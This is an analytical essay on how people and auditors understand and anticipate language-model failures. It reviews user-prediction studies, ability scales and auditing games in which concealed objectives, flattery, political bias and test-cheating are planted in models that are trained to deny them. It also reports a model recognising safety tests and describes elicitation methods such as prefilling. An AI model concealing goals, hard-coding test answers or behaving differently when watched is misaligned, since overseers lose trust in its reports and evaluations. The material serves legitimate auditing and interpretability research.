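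Someone who knew that language models read tokens might have expected trouble with letter puzzles, but probably not with "papa" in particular. Models agreed with each other about which English puzzles were difficult more than any of them agreed with people, although the researchers measured the two kinds of agreement somewhat differently. If this holds elsewhere, experience with one model's weaknesses may help a person predict another's.

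Asking the model how hard a task is does not help much. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam and found that they could identify the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the others barely tracked whether the models succeeded.

### Whether people can learn a model's failures

The practical standard assumes that people get better at anticipating failures as they gain experience. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested a faster method, telling people what a model does badly. They asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

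Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average effect was large, but the results varied widely by subject. The share of correct predictions rose from 13 to 87 per cent for questions about global facts, but fell from 64 to 12 per cent for moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent for machine learning. The participants seem to have applied some descriptions to questions outside their scope, the same kind of mistake the bank's loan officer made with the graduates.

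The study was small, and the participants were doctoral students and their friends. They also saw the same questions twice, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think. Even so, the study helps explain why Mozannar and colleagues, who had earlier given people the same kind of teaching, found that the teaching did not make them more accurate when they answered questions with a language model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that a person may correctly predict that the model will fail and still get the question wrong, because she doesn't know the answer either. A test of how accurately people answer with a model's help can therefore miss an improvement in how well they predict its failures, and vice versa.

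Teaching also works only if the failures form patterns that a person can remember. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required. They counted a pattern as worth teaching if the model got at least one in three questions of that kind wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such patterns, which covered 37.6 per cent of its errors. GPT-4o, a better model, had only one, which covered 11.2 per cent, so a person who had learned it perfectly would still have had no warning of the rest.

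There may be better ways to sort the problems, and two models are too few to establish a trend. But the easily described weaknesses would plausibly disappear first, since developers can also notice and fix them. The remaining errors would then be rarer but more scattered, and experience would be less useful for predicting them.

A more direct test of the practical standard would compare people who have used a model for a year with people who have just started, on questions new to both groups. Stringham and colleagues compared participants by background. Those with graduate training in computer science improved by 0.11 on average, and the others by 0.20, perhaps because the first group already knew more about language models. But training in computer science is not the same as long use of GPT-3.5. A fair comparison would also have to rule out the possibility that people who predict a model's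 errors well are the ones who keep using it.

Experience may not be enough to predict a model's failures. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not, and never fully learned its particular strengths and weaknesses. How well people learn probably depends heavily on feedback. When the code model leaves out a bracket, the program fails to run and its user finds out at once, but someone who asks a chatbot about medieval trade may never learn which answers were wrong. In the study by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, people often accepted wrong answers as correct, even though they had the option of saying they were not sure.

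A year of unnoticed errors could make a user more confident without making her better at predicting them. Ylikoski calls a similar problem the illusion of depth of understanding. People commonly think they know how a zip or a toilet works until they have to explain it. What-if questions can expose the illusion. A tester could ask the code model's user to predict the outcome for 50 new lists and say how sure she is of each prediction. If she is right on 60 per cent of the predictions she called 90 per cent certain, she understands the model less well than she thinks.

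### Matching questions to abilities

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to do systematically what an experienced user does by feel. They wrote 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences, or working out what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to a top level of 5 or above. A language model used the written instructions for each scale to score 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

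Suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question of where Sally will look for it might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Two of the scales measure how unusual a question is and how much it contains, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. For instance, a model has more chances to make a mistake on ten easy additions than on one. Another measure is how hard the answer is to guess.

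The researchers gave the questions to 15 language models and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeded half the time. They can then predict a result by comparing the model's abilities with the question's demands. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4. Making the question easier on that scale should improve the model's chances.

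This account supports what-if inferences, and people can use it without running the model, so it comes close to meeting de Regt's criterion of intelligibility even though it doesn't describe the network's parts. But Zhou and colleagues recommend a different method for making predictions, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that they trained to predict each model's successes from the scores. It is a more powerful predictor than comparing two lists, but a person cannot follow hundreds of trees in her head.

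They compared the random forest with a language model they trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a predictor that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the words in the question. The table gives the average AUC-ROC, with more weight on the more accurate models. For the second column of results, they left whole tasks out of the training data, and for the third they left out whole benchmarks, which are published collections of tasks.

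| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the scales | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Trained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The first two predictors did equally well on familiar tasks and differed only on new ones. There the embeddings did slightly worse than guessing, probably because they had picked up features of the questions that correlated with success on the old benchmarks but not on the new ones. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared a mechanism-based check with an ordinary probe. The figures from the two studies are not comparable, because Zhou and colleagues mixed easy and hard questions from many subjects, which makes it easier to rank right answers above wrong ones than within a single task.

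The method worked less well with models that reason at length before answering, which have since become standard. For GPT-4o, the AUC-ROC fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, OpenAI's first such model, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think the main problem was a shortage of very hard questions. The best models still had a good chance of success at the highest levels, so there were few clear failures to learn from.

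Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes the version of this work that later appeared in Nature, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o got 71 per cent of the original questions right, so always predicting success would have been 71 per cent accurate. The figure may also be an AUC-ROC rather than an accuracy, since the 2025 version gives 0.88 as GPT-4o's AUC-ROC on familiar tasks.

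Still, the scales help somewhat with each grade of anticipation. The predicted probabilities were off by about 1 percentage point on average for familiar tasks and 4 points for new benchmarks. Someone could therefore estimate a model's failure rate on new questions before running it on them, which a rate measured on old questions does not allow. The AUC-ROC figures show moderate success at grade 2. A person could sometimes reach grade 3 if she noticed that a new kind of task demanded more than the model could do. A very long nested list would presumably score high for the amount it contains, so she might expect trouble with it without seeing the bracket circuit, but she could not predict that the model would write one bracket too few. She would also get no warning about demands that have no scale, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some scales are missing, such as one for navigation.

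### Relying on a good record

Some philosophers think that a person does not need to understand a model at all to rely on it. Durán and Formanek's view, known as computational reliabilism, is that extensive testing can justify trust in an opaque model. Durán and Karin Jongsma have defended this view for medicine. Roughly, a doctor is justified in believing a model's output if the process that produced it usually gives correct results, even if no one can follow that process. Evidence that the process is reliable can include technical checks, a history of successful use and expert judgement.

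This is a reasonable position about grade 1. If careful tests show that one of two models makes half as many errors on the same patients, a hospital has good reason to choose it. But the success rate doesn't help the doctor with grade 2. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a predictor that knows only a model's average accuracy has an AUC-ROC of 0.5. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively, because users can't tell which of two similar requests it will get wrong.

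Distribution shift can also make the success rate inaccurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many common evaluations are outdated, cover a narrow set of tasks, or include questions from the models' training data.

A reliabilist can reply that a record justifies trust only under the conditions in which it was compiled. That is true, but someone then has to notice when those conditions have changed in a way that matters. A diagnostic model may work just as well with a new scanner but become unreliable when the patients' average age changes. A doctor could learn which changes matter from broader testing, from an account of the abilities each case demands, or from knowledge of the model's mechanism. If experts' judgement counts as evidence of reliability, reliabilists may already depend on someone who understands the model to some degree.

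Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which Kästner and Crook cite in support of mechanistic interpretability, requires overseers to understand a high-risk system only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The other abilities it lists are mostly those of a skilled user. Overseers should be able to watch for anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, remember that people tend to rely too much on such systems, and override or stop the system when necessary. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what can help someone interpret the output.

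These duties are closer to the practical standard than to the mechanistic one. They also require more than a good record, because an overseer can recognise unexpected performance only if she has fairly accurate expectations about particular cases. If she learned about the system only from a list of its known weaknesses, she might misapply the list, as some of Stringham and colleagues' participants did. She would probably learn more by predicting the system's output on varied cases, including unusual ones, and then checking which predictions were wrong.

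## Experiments that compare auditors with and without access to a model's internals

An overseer can check her predictions against what a system does, but without a complete list of its faults, she can't tell whether she has missed any. Researchers can address this by deliberately training a fault into a model and asking other people to find it. Comparing searchers who can examine the model's activations with those who can only talk to it suggests how much the internal information helps.

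### The auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an experiment, called an auditing game, with teams of people. They gave a language model the objective of pleasing reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They did this by training it on documents that described the objective, and then trained it to conceal the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective without knowing in advance what it was.

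The model's internals seem to have helped. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by looking at which features were active in a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into concepts. But this was only one of several techniques. The auditors also had a dataset that included some of the documents about the objective, so a good search could reveal it. Other techniques relied on clever questioning. In one, the auditor gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because training that stops a model from revealing something as an assistant may have less effect when it writes as somebody else.

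The game had four teams and several possible routes to the answer, so it can't show how well the teams would have done without access to the internals. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a game in which querying the models was not enough to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests. That result shows that querying has limits, but it doesn't show that access to internals would overcome them.

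### One investigator with different tools

People can't play such a game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, so they could repeat each investigation and change only the tools. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For example, some copies flatter every user, some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

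There are four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. The researchers trained two of the four on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and two on documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess, either by having it imitate answers that don't reveal the behaviour or by a tougher method that also penalised confessions.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools. The auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone.

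Five of the additional tools used the model's internals. Two turned activations into lists of concepts or words. Another was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The other two steered the model by adding a pattern to its activations to push its answers towards honesty or confessing.

Whether these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. For models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models that had learned from conversations, with the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. After the tougher training, the internal tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points for documents and 3.8 for conversations. Across all 56 models, these gains and losses almost cancelled out. But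 one tool, steering towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, so the other four must have added about 3 points on average.

The three best tools needed no access to internals. One gives the model the beginning of a text, without any sign of a chat, and lets it continue. Another has the model write the user's message. The third, prefilling, supplies the first few words of the model's reply. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, these techniques left its success rate at about 35 per cent. When a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for it, the rate rose to between 52 and 58 per cent.

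The techniques were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from using them more often and more inventively. This is good evidence for the value of skilled questioning, though a fair comparison has to account for the extra help the second model gave the auditor. The researchers also used AI to filter the output of some internal tools. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the tougher training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

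Results for single behaviours were more varied. One model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The auditor found this in 1 of 16 audits by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle. The sparse autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the auditor to ask about AI policy. When the auditor used prefilling with the second model's help, it found the behaviour in 15 audits, about as many as with the activation oracle.

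No tool for examining a model's internals helped with the models that praised only Anthropic's researchers. But when the auditor had one of these models write users' messages, many of the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then posed as people from different AI companies, which made the favouritism obvious. With this technique, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

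### Evidence that the auditor could not use

Sheshadri and colleagues first checked whether each tool's output contained useful information about the planted behaviour. They found that a tool's output could contain such information without helping the auditor, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the auditor didn't use a tool it had. In two thirds of the audits where it could have asked the model to continue a text, it never did. When it used prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

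Tools could also distract the auditor. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating these. In another condition, the auditor could read summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated testing program, had held with the model. Auditors that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them. Half of those with summaries used their questions to follow up possible problems Petri had flagged. This helped them find some behaviours, but they missed others that ordinary conversation usually revealed.

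In the most interesting failures, the auditor had the right evidence but drew no useful conclusion from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. The auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked whether the solutions were real.

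This is roughly what de Regt's theory would predict, since the auditor had the information but could not see what followed from it. Someone with more experience of programming contests might have read the same feature and immediately asked for a solution to an impossible problem. But the auditor had similar trouble with evidence from conversations. Petri's summaries plainly described one model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the auditor mistook this for flattery.

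The gap is weaker evidence against the mechanistic standard itself, because a list of active concepts does not describe a mechanism. An auditor with a complete description of the circuit behind the cheating might have done much better. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect the gap to narrow as agents become more capable.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

An earlier comparison gave a similar result and showed that a planted flaw can easily mislead researchers. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed encoded instructions, and one answered as if it knew the user's gender. The auditor was a small language model that usually saw a single exchange, with or without a tool.

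Reading activations generally helped the auditor, but prefilling a reply with words such as "My secret is" helped more. Prefilling succeeded over 90 per cent of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender. The secret word was harder to get by any method. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it, so its activations during the refusal may not contain the secret. An auditor who can read activations still has to ask a question that produces the relevant ones.

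In an earlier draft of the same study, internal tools seemed far better at revealing the secret word. The researchers had trained that model only on a small set of conversations about the secret, which left traces of the word in its activations even when it processed unrelated text. The tools became much less effective after the researchers added ten times as much unrelated material to the training data.

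Szablewski and colleagues studied this problem more systematically. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to detect from the activations of some models than others. It was often hardest to detect when the researchers built it into an ordinary stage of training instead of adding it afterwards. This suggests that natural flaws, which also arise in ordinary training, are harder to detect from a model's internals than planted ones. The models had only about a billion parameters each, so larger ones might behave differently.

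Natural flaws could also be easier to find, because nobody has trained the model to hide most of them. If a chatbot miscounts letters, for example, the error appears in its answers. An audit's difficulty also depends on the tools, some of which are flawed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle on the activations of a model with a secret word made the oracle worse at recovering that word.

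Auditors in these games know that there is something to find, which makes them less cautious than they would need to be in practice. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) included some models with no planted flaw. The models predicted stroke patients' outcomes from 25 facts about each patient. The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, which could only ask for predictions and calculate with them. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, but it also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models with no planted flaw. Many of the problems it reported across the study were real but small. Of the reported problems that the researchers could check, about 15 per cent did not seem to exist.

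The high success rate shows that good questioning can be enough to find flaws when they are large and the model has few inputs. It gives little evidence about whether questioning can find unanticipated flaws, because the instructions named the three kinds to look for. A simple program written by people who knew those kinds of flaw found all 24.

### Predicting instead of finding

Finding a planted flaw is also different from foreseeing a failure, because the auditor can keep trying prompts until the flaw appears.

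Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested prediction instead, using behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short function:

randomNum(max, min) = a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, plus min

Given 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model said 2 to 9, and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the function's behavior, the model made the error in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of working through the arithmetic.

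The researchers collected many such cases and turned them into what-if questions. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would greatly alter the behaviour. In some trials, it could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation. The predictor couldn't run the changed prompt or alter the activations, because either would have nearly revealed the answer.

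None of the tools improved its predictions. This is striking because all three had helped auditors in earlier games, and Karvonen had helped develop activation oracles. The result held with other predictors and after considerable effort to find better ways of using the tools. The tools' output did influence the predictor and sometimes helped, but misleading or incomplete information offset the gains.

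A likely reason is that the tools describe what is active but seldom what causes what. For questions where the change made a difference, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the cause only 0.6 per cent of the time. The tools might show that the model was representing both a range of numbers and the parameter names, but not whether one depended on the other. The predictor had to work that out, and could often guess it from the conversation anyway.

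By contrast, Huang and colleagues' check, which started from a causal account of the task, helped flag wrong answers in unfamiliar cases. This result is compatible with that of Karvonen and colleagues if knowing a mechanism supports inferences about what would happen under different conditions, but reading a few activations usually doesn't. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly concludes that tools such as activation oracles do not yet clearly improve AI agents that investigate other models.

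### Whether to aim for complete understanding

These results bear on a disagreement about what interpretability researchers should do. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, who worked on the modular-addition study, announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda urges researchers to choose a long-term goal that matters for safety, then a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that seems to track the goal. He argues that researchers can easily fool themselves, and that even a true finding about a network may be useless.

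Nanda's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misbehaviour in the company's tests, but only because it had become good at recognising them. The researchers recorded its activations for prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference while the model worked. It then seemed to stop recognising the tests, so they could be informative again. Nanda points out that this took one simple subtraction and used nothing from years of ambitious reverse-engineering. Such methods need careful checking, though, because the models that Sheshadri and colleagues steered towards honesty reported faults they did not have.

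His other example is his team's work on sparse autoencoders. The team spent the first half of 2024 trying to make them reproduce a model's activations more accurately. He thinks it learned little from this and more from asking what the tool was good for. Sparse autoencoders were useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The audits of the model biased against AI regulation fit this pattern, although sparse autoencoders helped very little in *AuditBench* as a whole.

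Leo Gao, who worked on the code model with the bracket circuit, defends the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares studying a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few messages. Each message rules out only a few possibilities, and the programmer can easily form a false picture. A debugger, which shows the program's state as it runs, often reveals at once that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks looking inside a model will matter most when rival explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model might be behaving well only to avoid suspicion.

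He also thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. This is a claim about grade 3 anticipation, and the bracket circuit supports it on a small scale. The subtraction that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 might fail on a later model that represents tests differently, and a researcher who knows only that it worked would have little warning.

Gao still measures how good explanations are. One of his tests replaces a model's activations with the values that a written explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still performs as well. He admits that every existing explanation scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, but takes this as a sign that there is plenty of room for measurable progress. He says that full understanding "might not even be possible", but that the benefits would justify the attempt.

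One reader of Gao's essay objected, much as Hendrycks and Hiscott do, that a large model has too much detail for anyone to hold in mind. The reader argued that answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturned the answer. The reader also asked why Gao calls the project ambitious if he would settle for answers that are merely more reliable than those from other methods. This is a fair challenge to the word "full", but it does little to weaken Gao's argument about foreseeing failures, since the bracket circuit was useful without a complete account of the code model.

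### Better scores without better understanding

A 2026 blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, makes the opposite objection to Nanda's approach. It distinguishes judging research by whether people learn how a model works from judging it by whether a chosen measure improves. Studying internals takes extra work, but researchers who do it have to compete with simpler methods on the same measure. The post predicts that projects will continue because they improve the measure, whether or not anyone learns anything from them.

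Its main example is the natural-language autoencoder. Anthropic, which developed it, acknowledges that users can't tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the description may include things the activation doesn't contain. Such a tool could help an auditor find a planted flaw even if nobody learns how the model produces the flawed behavior.

Cywiński and colleagues' earlier draft shows the worry is realistic. Internal tools scored well on the secret word because unusually narrow training had left traces, and a team judging its progress by those scores would have thought it was getting better at reading models in general. But the researchers found the problem by improving the test, which is what Nanda would recommend. The objection is strongest against measures that a tool can do well on for the wrong reasons, and weaker against Karvonen and colleagues' what-if questions,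 because answering many of them correctly is close to what Kuorikoski and Ylikoski mean by understanding.

The dispute partly repeats the philosophers' disagreement. Like Páez and Lenhard, Nanda values what people can do with a model, while Gao wants to know how the model's parts produce its behaviour. Gao's debugger is useful for much the same reason that the mechanic's knowledge of a radiator is.

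But Nanda's side still works with internals. The researchers who subtracted a pattern from Claude's activations changed its behaviour, so the pattern counts as a cause on Woodward's account. They did not need to know how the network produced the pattern or what later layers did with it. They had more mechanistic knowledge than the code model's user and far less than the analyst with his diagram, and they put it to practical use.

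Nanda and Gao also disagree about how to use limited time, a question the philosophers mostly leave aside. Nanda could accept that a complete mechanistic explanation would be the best kind of understanding and still think it would take too long to pursue, especially if dangerous systems arrive soon. Even if simple methods are more useful today, which Gao could accept, Gao could still expect them to fail on the systems that matter most. Further audits of planted flaws won't settle this. A better test would be for both sides to predict when a safety method that works on one model will stop working on its successor, and to check those predictions once the successor exists.
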